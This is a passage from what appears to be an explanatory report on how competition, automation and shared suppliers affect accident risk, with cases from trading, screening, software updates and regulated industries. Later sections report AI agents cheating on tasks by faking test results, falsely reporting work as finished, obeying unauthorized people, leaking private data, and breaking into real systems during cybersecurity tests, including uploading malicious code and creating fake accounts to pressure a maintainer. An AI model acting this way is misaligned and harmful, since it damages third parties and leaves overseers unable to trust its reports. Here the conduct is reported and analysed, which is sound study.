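A human decision protects the people on the ground only if the human has some way to discover a mistake. If the file on the building was out of date, an officer who checked the recommendation against it would have approved the recommendation however long he took. A recent photograph might have shown a school. Buildings don't move, so the delay in getting one would probably not have mattered much, and Work's argument about machine speed does little to explain why nobody waited.

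### When removing a check makes things safer

Sometimes the human check is the weaker part of the system. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram. A randomised trial with about 106,000 women compared this with a system in which AI scored every mammogram for risk. In the AI group, one radiologist read most mammograms with the AI's help, and two radiologists read only the riskiest.

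Gommers and colleagues reported the full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Radiologists using AI found 80.5 percent of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 percent for two radiologists without it, without raising more false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12 percent less common with AI, though the difference was not statistically significant. Interim results had shown that AI reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44 percent.

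Radiologists are as prone to automation bias as other people. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced classified about 80 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20 percent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82 and 45 percent.

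This bias matters more when the AI is wrong more often. If 30 percent of its suggestions are wrong, an inexperienced reader with those success rates classifies 62 percent of mammograms correctly. If 2 percent are wrong, the same reader classifies 79 percent correctly, though each wrong suggestion is still just as likely to mislead them.

The automated check in Claude Code also did better than people. It blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's study. The testers stopped only six that it would have let through, so using both would have raised the share blocked to 89.6 percent. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those with the automated check. This comparison is weaker because users chose their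 own settings and may have been doing different kinds of work.

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That makes sense if a person who sees three requests a week reads them more carefully than one who sees 200 a day. An organisation that moves its reviewers from routine actions to a few dangerous ones can therefore both reduce accidents and save time. Shortening every review may save time without reducing accidents.

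Few managers can tell whether a human check is worth keeping unless they measure what their reviewers catch. Airports have long done this by inserting fake images of weapons into the X-rays that security staff examine. A software company could plant known faults among the changes it sends for review and track the share that reviewers catch alongside the number of changes shipped.

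## Speed contests and shared suppliers

A company can test its reviewers by planting faults, but this doesn't show how its systems will behave alongside other companies' systems. Some accidents happen because many organisations each make reasonable decisions that together cause harm. These accidents are best measured in financial markets, because exchanges record every order and regulators can demand the records.

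### Paying for microseconds

Most stock exchanges trade continuously, processing orders one at a time as they arrive. Market makers are firms that offer both to buy and to sell a share, and they earn the spread, the small gap between their two prices. Suppose a market maker offers to sell 1,000 shares at £10.01, and then public news makes them worth £10.05. The market maker rushes to cancel its offer while other firms rush to accept it. The firm whose message arrives first gains or saves £40.

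People are far too slow for these trading races, so firms leave the decisions to software and pay for microwave links, undersea cables and space next to the exchange's computers to make it faster. If five equally fast firms share £10 million a year from such races, each gets £2 million. If only one firm buys a faster link, for £1.5 million a year, it wins every race and makes £8.5 million. Once all five have bought the link, they are equally fast again and each makes only £0.5 million, but a firm that gave it up would make nothing.

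Ordinary market data don't include failed orders, so they don't show who lost a race to trade. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) uses all 2.2 billion messages between traders and the London Stock Exchange about the shares of 350 large companies over 43 days in 2015. For each of the 100 largest companies, there were an average of 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner typically beat the first loser by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. These races made up 22 percent of trading volume, and six firms won 82 percent of them.

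The average race was worth only about £2. Market makers widen their spreads to cover their losses from the races, which costs investors about 50p more on a £10,000 trade. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending the races would cut the cost of trading, measured by the spread, by 17 percent. Their worldwide figure of about $5 billion a year is much less certain, because they extrapolated it from nine weeks in one country. The races have probably continued since. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026) calls them the leading explanation for orders that reach the Chicago Mercantile Exchange within microseconds of each other.

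This cost is modest, and electronic trading as a whole has made investing cheaper. For accident risk, the margin by which firms win races matters more than the money. A firm whose software spends an extra ten microseconds checking each order for mistakes may lose races it would otherwise have won.

### The Flash Crash

On May 6, 2010, American share prices fell by 5 to 6 percent within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. Staff of two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), investigated the crash. The blog post *Flash Crash report released* (2010) reproduces the summary of their findings.

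Investors were already nervous about European debt. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. These contracts track the S&P 500 share index. Each minute, the company's program tried to sell 9 percent of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of price.

High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of these contracts and soon began reselling them. During one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts, mostly with each other, but added only about 200 to their holdings. The program sold faster because volume had risen, although there were few new buyers. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the exchange paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Prices then stabilised and began to rise.

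By then the trouble had spread to individual shares. Many trading firms had systems that paused automatically when prices moved too far, so staff could check what was happening. Some firms then returned cautiously, but many withdrew completely. There were almost no buyers left, and some shares sold for a cent. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

In *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash*, Berman (2010) reports that firms told SEC investigators they could not tell whether the prices on their screens were real or a data error, and thought it prudent to stop trading either way. Shares in Procter & Gamble had fallen by 23 percent when sellers could not find buyers for about $25 million of them at that price, and the fall reached 36 percent before the shares recovered. Each firm's pause protected that firm, but because the firms paused at different times, those still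 trying to sell had nobody to sell to.

Changing one agent might have prevented this crash. The same fund company had once made a similar sale using methods that took account of price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell, compared with 20 minutes this time. But the market was already fragile, since offers to buy E-mini contracts had fallen by 55 percent before the sale began. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) concludes that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse by taking the last contracts available at a price before slower traders could.

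The regulators responded by requiring every exchange to pause trading in a large company's shares if the price moved by 10 percent within five minutes, so firms no longer had to decide separately when to stop.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of American share trading. In July 2012 the SEC approved a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders, due to start on August 1, and Knight wrote new software to take part. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what went wrong. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

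A technician failed to copy the new software to one of eight servers, and that server still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new software reused a setting that had once switched on the old code. When orders arrived on August 1, the eighth server ran the old code, which no longer stopped once it had bought or sold enough. It turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 45 minutes, and Knight lost more than $460 million.

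Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error, but nobody acted on them. Then, while trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new software from the seven servers that were working, and those servers began to run the old code too.

The SEC did not find that competition had rushed Knight. A firm that wasn't ready on August 1 might have lost orders to rivals, but having a second technician check eight servers would not have taken long. Much of the accident was therefore due to carelessness, though automation made it as large as it was. The SEC wrote that speed "can turn an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event".

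Knight also paid $12 million to settle the charges, according to NYU Law's *Knight Capital Americas LLC*. That is less than 3 percent of what the accident cost it, so a larger fine would probably have added little deterrence. A rule already required every broker with direct access to exchanges to have controls against faulty orders, but the SEC found that Knight had been breaking it for more than a year.

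### Auctions instead of races

*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2013) proposed to end the races by changing how exchanges match orders. In a frequent batch auction, an exchange collects orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then matches them all at a single price, regardless of which arrived first.

In the earlier example, the market maker would usually have time to cancel its offer of £10.01 before the next auction. If it didn't, the other firms would have to bid against each other for the 1,000 shares, pushing the price to about £10.05. The £40 would then go to the market maker instead of the fastest buyer. Being ten microseconds faster would help a firm only if the news came so close to an auction that its order arrived in time and its rivals' orders didn't. That would happen about once in 10,000 races, so the average value of the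 advantage would fall from £40 to less than a penny.

Batch auctions would let firms use more safeguards. A check that takes a thousandth of a second would make a firm lose almost every race in a continuous market, but it would make an order miss its auction only about 1 percent of the time. Budish and colleagues also expect batching to make small flash crashes less likely, because market makers who no longer fear fast rivals can offer to trade more shares.

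Auctions a tenth of a second apart still leave too little time for a person to intervene. Knight's faulty server could have taken part in 27,000 of them in 45 minutes. The economist Ravi Jagannathan found that auctions a minute apart would make price crashes significantly less severe, but many investors would dislike waiting that long. *Clearing time randomization and transaction fees for auction market design* (2024) concludes that neither auctions nor continuous trading is best by every measure.

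Some evidence comes from Taiwan, which made the opposite change in March 2020, when its stock exchange replaced auctions every five seconds with continuous trading (Taipei Times, 2020). In *On the Effects of Continuous Trading*, Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko (2021) found that market makers then lost more to better-informed or faster traders, as the theory predicts, but that a fall in other trading costs partly offset this. An earlier version of the paper reported that total trading costs rose.

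Citadel Securities' *Market Lens Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) compared Taiwan with Hong Kong and concluded the opposite, that spreads narrowed and prices became more stable. Citadel Securities is a market maker, so it has an interest in the result. Neither study is conclusive, because the change came during the pandemic's market turmoil and Taiwan's auctions were 50 times as long as the interval in the example.

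Major exchanges have not adopted frequent batch auctions, according to *Minimalist Market Design* (2024). Exchanges sell fast connections and data, which would be worth less without the races. Some have instead tried speed bumps, such as the 350-microsecond delay that the American exchange IEX applies to orders to protect slower traders. *The Value of a Millisecond* (2017) found that trading became more expensive in the wider market when the Canadian exchange TSX Alpha introduced a delay in 2015 that some market makers' orders could skip. A speed bump on one exchange can therefore move the problem to others.

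A similar rule for AI might allow developers to release frontier models only on the first day of each quarter. A developer that finished a week before its rival would then usually gain no head start. But a developer running a week late would have to wait three months for the next date, so it might cut its testing more than it would without the rule.

### Ten firms and one model

Organisations' decisions can also combine to cause harm without a race. A monoculture arises when many organisations rely on the same or very similar systems. Suppose ten hospitals each use an AI model to schedule emergency care, and a given model has a 1 percent chance of failing on a given day.

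| | Ten independent models | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of hospitals affected per day | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance that at least one fails (%) | 9.6 | 1 |
| Chance that at least two fail (%) | 0.4 | 1 |
| Chance that all ten fail | Practically zero | 1 percent |

Each of the ten hospitals faces a 1 percent daily risk of failure, whether they use independent models or share one. With independent models, a hospital whose model fails can almost always send its patients to another. With a shared model, all ten fail together about once every 100 days. If the shared model failed on only 0.8 percent of days, every manager would have a good reason to choose it, because it would fail less often at their own hospital, and the loss of a working hospital nearby is an externality that falls mostly on other hospitals' patients.

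A monoculture can be safer when a single failure anywhere would be disastrous, such as a model revealing how to make a weapon. Ten independent models are nearly ten times as likely as one to cause such a failure. In Choi and colleagues' release model, linked risks between two developers can also strengthen the pressure to release or encourage each to wait for the other.

Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) that firms hiring from the same pool of applicants can be worse off if they share an algorithm, even when it never breaks down and is more accurate than the method it replaces.

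Suppose two firms, picking in random order, each hire one person from a large pool with one outstanding applicant. Each firm's recruiter independently ranks that applicant first half the time. An algorithm ranks the applicant first 60 percent of the time and second another 12 percent. If both firms rely on their own recruiters, one of them hires the outstanding applicant 75 percent of the time. If both use the algorithm, this falls to 72 percent, because the firm that picks second has no independent ranking to correct the algorithm's mistake.

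Both firms will still choose the algorithm. If its rival uses a recruiter, a firm has a 45 percent chance of hiring the outstanding applicant with the algorithm and a 37.5 percent chance with its own recruiter. If its rival uses the algorithm, the firm's chance is 36 percent with the algorithm and 35 percent with a recruiter. Each firm therefore ends up with a 36 percent chance, though each would have had 37.5 percent if both had used their own recruiters. The loss in this example is small, and a sufficiently accurate algorithm would remove it.

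Buying models from different suppliers may not bring much diversity. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Two models choosing wrong answers at random on a four-option question would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across companies. Goel, Struber and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025).

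This makes it less useful to have one model check another. If a model makes a mistake in 5 percent of medical letters and a second model independently misses 5 percent of those mistakes, one letter in 400 goes out wrong. If the second model misses half of them because it shares the same blind spots, one letter in 40 does. But the measurements come from tests with fixed answers, so a hospital can't tell from them how much its own two models' mistakes overlap.

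### The CrowdStrike update

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers running its Falcon software. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers crashed, less than 1 percent of all Windows machines. But many belonged to airlines, banks and hospitals. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights and put its losses at $500 million. The insurance company Parametrix estimated that the largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion.

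According to the analysis CrowdStrike published that August, the update required the software to read 21 pieces of information when it had been given only 20. A fault in CrowdStrike's checking program let the mistake through. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the computers by hand.

This was a conventional software failure, not an AI one, and it doesn't show that the customers chose badly. A hospital that wrote its own security software would probably be easier to attack. Many customers had delayed new versions of Falcon as a precaution, but those settings didn't apply to this kind of update. CrowdStrike sent these updates to everyone without trying them on a few customers first, so that it could respond quickly to new attacks. It later began releasing them in stages and gave customers more control over them.

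Adopters that rent an AI model depend on its developer in much the same way. For example, an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o overly flattering reached ChatGPT's users within days. A developer can limit such failures by releasing updates gradually and letting business customers keep an older version, but supporting several versions costs money, and security fixes then reach some customers later.

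### Are such accidents inevitable?

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will have serious accidents however hard people try to prevent them. He identified two properties that make such accidents likely. Interactive complexity means parts affect each other in ways operators don't expect and can't quickly understand. Tight coupling means one event follows another so quickly, or with so little slack, that nobody can step in.

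Knight's accident involved both complexity and tight coupling. Few people could have guessed that a reused setting would reactivate old code, and Knight lost $10 million a minute while it looked for the cause. Perrow also warned that safety devices can add complexity. In the Flash Crash, firms' automatic pauses helped remove buyers from the market, while the exchange's five-second pause loosened the coupling and seems to have helped end the fall in the E-mini.

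Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, replied that some organisations run hazardous systems for years with very few accidents. They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear power. On a carrier, crews train constantly, several people watch the same operation, and even a junior sailor can stop a landing. Knight had no second person checking the servers and no clear procedure for disconnecting them.

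Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a study of accidents and near misses with American nuclear weapons. He found more support for Perrow, partly because organisations had hidden or misread their near misses. The disagreement is hard to resolve because a long period without a disaster may be due to good management or luck.

The Berkeley examples are also a poor guide to competitive markets, because a navy doesn't lose customers to a rival that trains its crews less. A company that keeps spare staff and tolerates delays pays for them every day, and may never learn which accidents they prevented. Perrow's theory helps identify where such slack is most valuable, but it doesn't give the probability of an accident, so a manager can't use it alone to decide how much slack to pay for.

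### Markets made of AI agents

AI agents that negotiate with each other could make more of the economy resemble a financial market. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Bansal, Hua and colleagues at Microsoft built a simulated market in which some AI agents bought on behalf of customers and others sold on behalf of businesses. The buying agents tended to accept the first offer they received, so replying quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times as much advantage as making a better offer.

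If real shopping agents behave this way, a business whose agent stops to ask an employee about an unusual order will lose sales to one whose agent answers immediately. To give businesses time for checks, a marketplace could hold all offers until a deadline, much like a batch auction, and then show them in random order.

Groups of agents can also develop faults that tests of a single agent don't reveal. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, repeatedly paired language models and rewarded them for choosing the same name from a list. The groups settled on shared names without any central instruction. Some groups favoured particular names even though the models showed no such preference when tested individually. A small number of agents that always chose a different name could sometimes change the whole group's choice. An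 attacker who controlled a few agents might be able to spread a dangerous habit in the same way.

The way people connect agents affects how errors spread. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested 180 combinations of models, tasks and arrangements. Agents that worked separately, without checking each other, amplified errors 17-fold, compared with about fourfold when a central agent coordinated them. Coordination greatly improved results on a financial task that the agents could divide up, but every multi-agent arrangement did worse than a single agent on tasks that required a long sequence of steps. An adopter therefore can't assume that adding agents protects against errors as a second opinion would.

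In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), Shapira, Wendler and colleagues gave AI agents email accounts, lasting memory and control of computers, and had twenty researchers interact with them for two weeks. Some agents obeyed people who had no authority over them, revealed private information or reported finishing tasks they had not finished. Unsafe practices also spread from one agent to another. The study took place in a laboratory with a small number of agents, and the researchers were looking for failures and describe selected cases, so it shows what can happen but not how often. A developer can run similar tests with copies of its own agent, but its customers' agents will also deal with other companies' agents, which the developer may never have been able to test.

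## Does competition always make products less safe?

When buyers accept the first offer, a business that stops to check an order loses the sale. But a business can also lose sales by being careless, so competition could make products more or less safe. AI companies publish too little about their testing to show which effect is stronger. Economists have better data on older industries, where regulators keep records of inspections and accidents. Four of their studies reached different results, and the reasons they differ help predict where competition is likely to make AI safer.

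### Customers who want a lenient test

New York State requires emissions tests for cars, and private garages and dealers do most of the testing. The state fixes the price of a test, so stations can't compete on price, but they can attract customers by passing cars that should fail. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million tests done at 11,423 stations between 2007 and 2010.

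About 93 percent of cars passed. After adjustment for differences in the cars, the area and the year, the pass rate was 0.09 percentage points higher for each additional station within 0.2 miles. That is 9 more passes per 10,000 cars, of which about 700 normally fail. The first nearby rival had roughly three times this effect, and further rivals added to it up to about the sixth.

The researchers couldn't observe cheating directly, so they looked for patterns it would produce. Some stations tested only vehicles from their own fleets and had no customers to lose. Their pass rates did not rise with the number of stations nearby. Cars built before 2001 were easier to pass fraudulently, because the rules let them be tested with more self-checks incomplete. Competition raised the pass rate for these cars but had almost no effect on newer ones. Stations in their first year responded to rivals about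 four times as strongly as established stations did.

Stations had a financial reason to be lenient. A driver whose car failed was 11 percent less likely to return to the same station the next year, and a regular repair customer is worth far more than a test fee of $27 or less. The state carried out nearly 7,000 audits in 2010 to catch offenders, and it revoked 66 licences and suspended 109.

Carmakers may respond to competition in a similar way. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes a study that linked fiercer competition to more cheating on emissions. The researchers measured competition partly by counting how many similar cars a buyer could choose instead.

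### Credit ratings after a third agency grew

Credit rating agencies judge how likely companies are to repay their debts. Investors rely on the ratings, but the rated companies usually pay for them and want high ones. Two agencies, Moody's and Standard & Poor's, dominated the business until a third, Fitch, expanded. In the typical industry, Fitch's share of bond ratings rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007.

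Fitch grew faster in some industries than in others. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) used this difference to study how the two older agencies responded. When Fitch's share was 14 percentage points higher, their ratings were higher on average, equivalent to raising one firm in five by one notch. Comparing each firm only with itself over time reduced the increase to one firm in nine, and the statistical evidence was weaker.

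Ratings also became worse at predicting defaults. Where Fitch's share was low, firms with "speculative" ratings were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as firms with "investment grade" ratings, compared with only 2.2 times as likely where its share was high.

Becker and Milbourn think the most likely explanation is that competition made a good reputation less valuable. A strict agency annoys paying customers today in the hope of keeping investors' trust, and therefore its business, for years. If a rival will take some of that future business, the agency gains less from being strict. Feedback is also slow, because agencies first rate many bonds ten or twenty years before the final repayment is due. They contrast this with research on share analysts, whose work improved with competition. Investors who use analysts' forecasts pay for them indirectly and soon find out whether they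 were right.

The finding about credit ratings is disputed. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bae, Kang and Wang, 2015) found no relation between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings after controlling for unobserved differences between industries. The evidence that competition corrupted emissions tests is much stronger because it comes from several independent patterns.

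### Airlines with less money

*Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) studied data on 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986. When an airline's operating margin (profit before interest and tax as a share of revenue) was 7.6 percentage points higher, its accident rate the following year was 7.4 percent lower. For an airline with the average accident rate of the early 1980s, that would mean 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42.

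The link between profits and safety was stronger when Rose compared each airline with its own record over time. This suggests that money itself matters, not just that some managers are good at both making money and preventing accidents. The link was strongest for the smaller airlines, and there was no clear pattern for the largest. The largest may find it easier to borrow in a bad year, or safety inspectors may give them less freedom to cut costs.

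The study measured profit, not competition. A price war could make flying more dangerous by leaving small airlines short of money for maintenance, but that doesn't seem to have happened on a large scale after the United States deregulated its airlines in 1978. *Financial Influences on Airline Safety* (Rose, 1987) found no industry-wide decline in safety, and weak evidence that accident rates improved relative to the earlier trend.

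According to BYU, however, a later study by the management professor Peter Madsen found that airlines' accident risk was highest when they were very close to their financial targets, and fell as they moved further above or below them. A manager who is slightly short of a target may be able to reach it by postponing some maintenance, which would not be enough for a manager who is far short.

### Nuclear plants that had to compete

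Starting in the late 1990s, American utilities sold about half of the country's nuclear reactors to companies that compete in wholesale electricity markets. The other half stayed with utilities whose prices the government regulated, so researchers could compare the two groups before and after the sales. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) found that safety improved at the reactors that were sold, although some policymakers had feared that the new owners would neglect it.

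In an article for the London School of Economics, Hausman (2014) reports that the plants that changed hands had fewer fires, fewer serious enforcement actions and fewer unplanned power changes caused by malfunctions. Their workers also received less radiation. The estimates were imprecise because such events are rare. But the plants were producing more electricity than before, which one might expect to cause more accidents.

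Her explanation is that an unsafe plant loses money when it has to shut down. Suppose a reactor produces 24,000 megawatt-hours a day, which cost $10 each to generate and sell for $40. Each day of closure costs its owner $720,000 in lost profit, on top of the repairs. A regulated utility lost less from a closure if it could pass its costs on to customers.

This result has also been hard to confirm. In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, Lei and Tsai (2019) corrected what they saw as errors in the data and methods and found a much smaller effect on emergency shutdowns, which was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman replied in *Comment* (2019). Both sides' results are at least compatible with the view that competition did not make the plants measurably less safe.

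That conclusion covers only common, minor events. Nobody can measure how the sales affected the risk of a meltdown, and Hausman warns that owners have too little reason to prevent one because the law limits their liability. She also says the result depends on a regulator strict enough to close unsafe plants, and that an owner about to close a plant permanently might skip repairs.

### Why the results differ

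Four differences between these industries seem to matter:

| Industry | Can customers judge safety? | Do paying customers want it? | Does a failure cost the firm money? | Is a regulator watching? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions tests | They see only a pass or a fail | Many just want a pass | Only if the state catches it cheating | Yes, but cheating is hard to detect |
| Credit ratings | Not for years | Investors do, but the firms that pay often don't | Slowly, through its reputation | Not over individual ratings |
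| Airlines | Only roughly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nuclear power | Hardly at all | They buy electricity, whichever plant it comes from | Yes, through lost output | Yes, and it can close the plant |

Nuclear power is the most instructive case, because electricity customers do nothing to reward a safe plant. Competition still seems not to have made plants less safe, because a breakdown costs the owner a lot of money and a regulator checks the plant closely. Products can therefore stay safe under competition even if customers never think about safety.

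A large potential loss isn't always enough to make a company careful, as Boeing showed when it developed the 737 MAX. Managers also have to believe that the failure could happen. Minor shutdowns often remind the owner of a nuclear plant of the risk, while a company that has never had a serious accident may keep underestimating the risk until one happens.

The quality of supervision also matters, though perhaps only slightly once the rules are strict. *Regulation, Compliance, and Proximity* (Amore, Le Coq and Schwenen, 2025) found that doubling inspectors' experience at an American nuclear plant raised staff scores in emergency training by 0.3 percentage points.

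Four industries are too few to show which condition matters most, especially since they differ in many other ways. Comparisons within an industry are more reliable. Fleet and public stations did the same tests under the same rules, but only the public stations, which could lose customers, became more lenient when they had more rivals.

### Where competition should help AI safety

These conditions suggest that competition will improve some kinds of AI safety and weaken others, even within the same product. A company that buys a coding agent doesn't want it to delete files, and will notice if it does, so competition should reward developers whose agents make fewer of these errors. Tsoy's model, in which adopters spend on safety to take customers from each other, applies to these errors.

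Safeguards against misuse are more like emissions tests. Users who want help with a cyberattack prefer the most lenient model, users with innocent requests prefer one that never refuses by mistake, and the victims of misuse aren't customers. Leniency may also do more damage with AI than it did in New York, because one lenient model can serve every attacker who can get access to it, while a lenient station adds only the pollution of the cars it passes.

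Customers also can't judge tests that a developer runs inside its own systems. The developer has a motive to be careful because it loses something if a test goes wrong, as OpenAI did when it had to pause training. But no American regulator has clear authority to shut down a dangerous model, as one does with a nuclear plant, and the bills that would create such a regulator are still pending.

AI auditors could have the same conflict of interest as credit rating agencies, which are usually paid by the issuers of the debt they rate. If developers choose and pay the companies that check their models, an auditor that finds too many problems may lose work to a more lenient one. More auditors would then make the checks cheaper without making them stricter. A regulator could avoid this by assigning an auditor to each developer and paying the auditors from a common fund.

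### Do business customers pay for safety?

Much of the available evidence on whether customers will pay more for safer models is indirect. The best evidence would be a price difference between two models that are equally capable but not equally safe. But models differ in ability, speed and price, so a company that chooses an expensive model may be paying for better answers rather than safety.

Some evidence suggests that buyers care about reliability. Nvidia presumably added security controls for OpenClaw because it expected companies to want them. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of dishonesty that would have annoyed business customers in particular, though the cancellation doesn't show how much they would have paid to avoid it.

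The evidence is less encouraging for safeguards against misuse. US government testers had found that DeepSeek's earlier models were weak at refusing harmful requests, but this evidently didn't deter the startup Lindy from moving to DeepSeek to save money. Any extra misuse would mostly have harmed other people.

Even buyers who want reliability will pay only for the reliability they can observe. Suppose a company gives an agent 1,000 tasks a month, and each time the agent cheats, for example by faking a test result, the company spends $500 to find and repair the damage. An agent that cheats on 1 percent of tasks instead of 5 percent saves $20,000 a month, so the company should be willing to pay up to $20 more per task. If the company notices only one in ten cases of cheating, the more honest agent seems worth only $2 more per task.

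### The same market, very different models

In early December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched the Frontier Hazard Tracker, a public record of its own safety tests. It includes how often AI agents cheated across 25 scenarios:

| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0 |
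| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8 |

These companies sell to many of the same customers, so if competition determined how much care a developer takes, their models would cheat at much more similar rates. OpenAI faces some of the strongest competition in the industry, and its model cheated least. A developer whose model cheats in half of its runs therefore can't plausibly say that competition forced it to take less care.

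Differences between companies don't fully explain the results either, because Google's two models are almost as far apart as the best and worst in the table. Google's Flash models are its faster, cheaper line. Perhaps Google trains its cheaper models less carefully, or perhaps smaller models are harder to train not to cheat. Only the first explanation would have much to do with competition.

Wide variation could still have a structural cause, because honest and dishonest models can sell side by side when buyers can't see cheating. The tracker could help test this. If customers now leave the models at the bottom of the table, that would suggest they had lacked information, but if they stay, they may care more about price.

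The exact figures warrant some caution because Gray Swan, a security company, benefits from publicity about unsafe models. Its scenarios may also lead agents to misbehave more often than ordinary work does. A model might behave better when it detects a test, much as Volkswagen's cars reduced their emissions when they detected one.

### Break-ins during cybersecurity tests

The accidents of summer 2026 are a reason not to blame competition for every safety failure. Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

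Anthropic also blamed the models' behaviour, saying that they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, although it found no attempt to hide what they had done. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three. With OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, four competing developers had disclosed similar accidents within a few months.

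The race between the four may have made them careless, but their models had also all recently become good at hacking, and all four developers tested this ability in similar ways. A test environment that safely contained last year's model might not contain this year's, even if its developer had no rivals.

The UK AI Security Institute had a similar accident, although it is a government body with no customers to lose. In its July test, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The test ran with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. When the institute later replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person, the model attacked just as often. Competition might still have influenced how Anthropic trained the model, but it can't easily explain how the institute set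 up the test.

Neither these accounts nor Alan Chan's remark about missing internal safeguards contains evidence that competition contributed. It is reasonable to suspect that it did, because monitoring is expensive, but an investigator would need more specific evidence to confirm it, such as a message showing that a team skipped a check of the internet connection to meet a launch date.

### What experts believe about competition

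Researchers sometimes ask experts when direct evidence is scarce. Saeri and colleagues surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which panel members answer anonymously, read each other's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their answers. Anonymity makes it harder for a famous member to dominate, and sharing reasons can clear up misunderstandings.

The experts rated "competitive dynamics" at 3.49 on a severity scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), tied with "dangerous capabilities" for the highest of 24 risks. Their 16.6 percent estimate for a catastrophe had a 95 percent confidence interval of 12.0 to 21.6 percent. That interval reflects how much the experts' answers varied, so it doesn't account for any mistake they all shared.

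The experts also considered a scenario in which governments and companies adopt practical safety measures. In that scenario, only five risks still had a chance of catastrophe above 10 percent, and competition was not one of them. The panel seems to think that races between developers are dangerous but that policy can reduce the danger.

The numbers are open to doubt. Even with the safety measures, the experts gave every one of the 24 risks more than a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in five years would be above 70 percent. The panel's implied figure is lower because the risks overlap, and a loss of $100 billion is enough to count as a catastrophe. But people who rate a long list of dangers one at a time may give each a moderate probability without checking what those probabilities imply together.

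A more basic limitation of the study is that the definition the experts used already assumed that racing leads to unsafe releases, so their ratings of how bad this would be can't be evidence that it happens.

### What would show that structure caused a harm?

The emissions study is a good model for better evidence. It compared stations with many and few rivals, included a group that couldn't lose customers, and checked whether the effect was larger where cheating was easier. Researchers could ask similar questions about AI developers if they had records of how long each test was supposed to take and how long it took.

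Suppose a regulator collected these records for 40 releases. In 20 of them, a rival launched a similar model during testing, and the developers cut their tests from a planned 30 days to an average of 22. In the other 20, no rival did, and the developers cut their tests to an average of 28 days. The rival's launch would seem to account for six of the eight days lost in the first group. If most developers reacted this way, and kept doing so under new managers, the cause would be structural. If two companies made nearly all of the cuts, their own conduct would be the better explanation.

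The regulator would also have to rule out causes that affect several developers at once, such as a new chip. A new law could help if it covered only some developers, just as only half of the nuclear plants were sold. The comparison would be less reliable than the one between reactors, because developers the law didn't cover might speed up to take customers from those it did.

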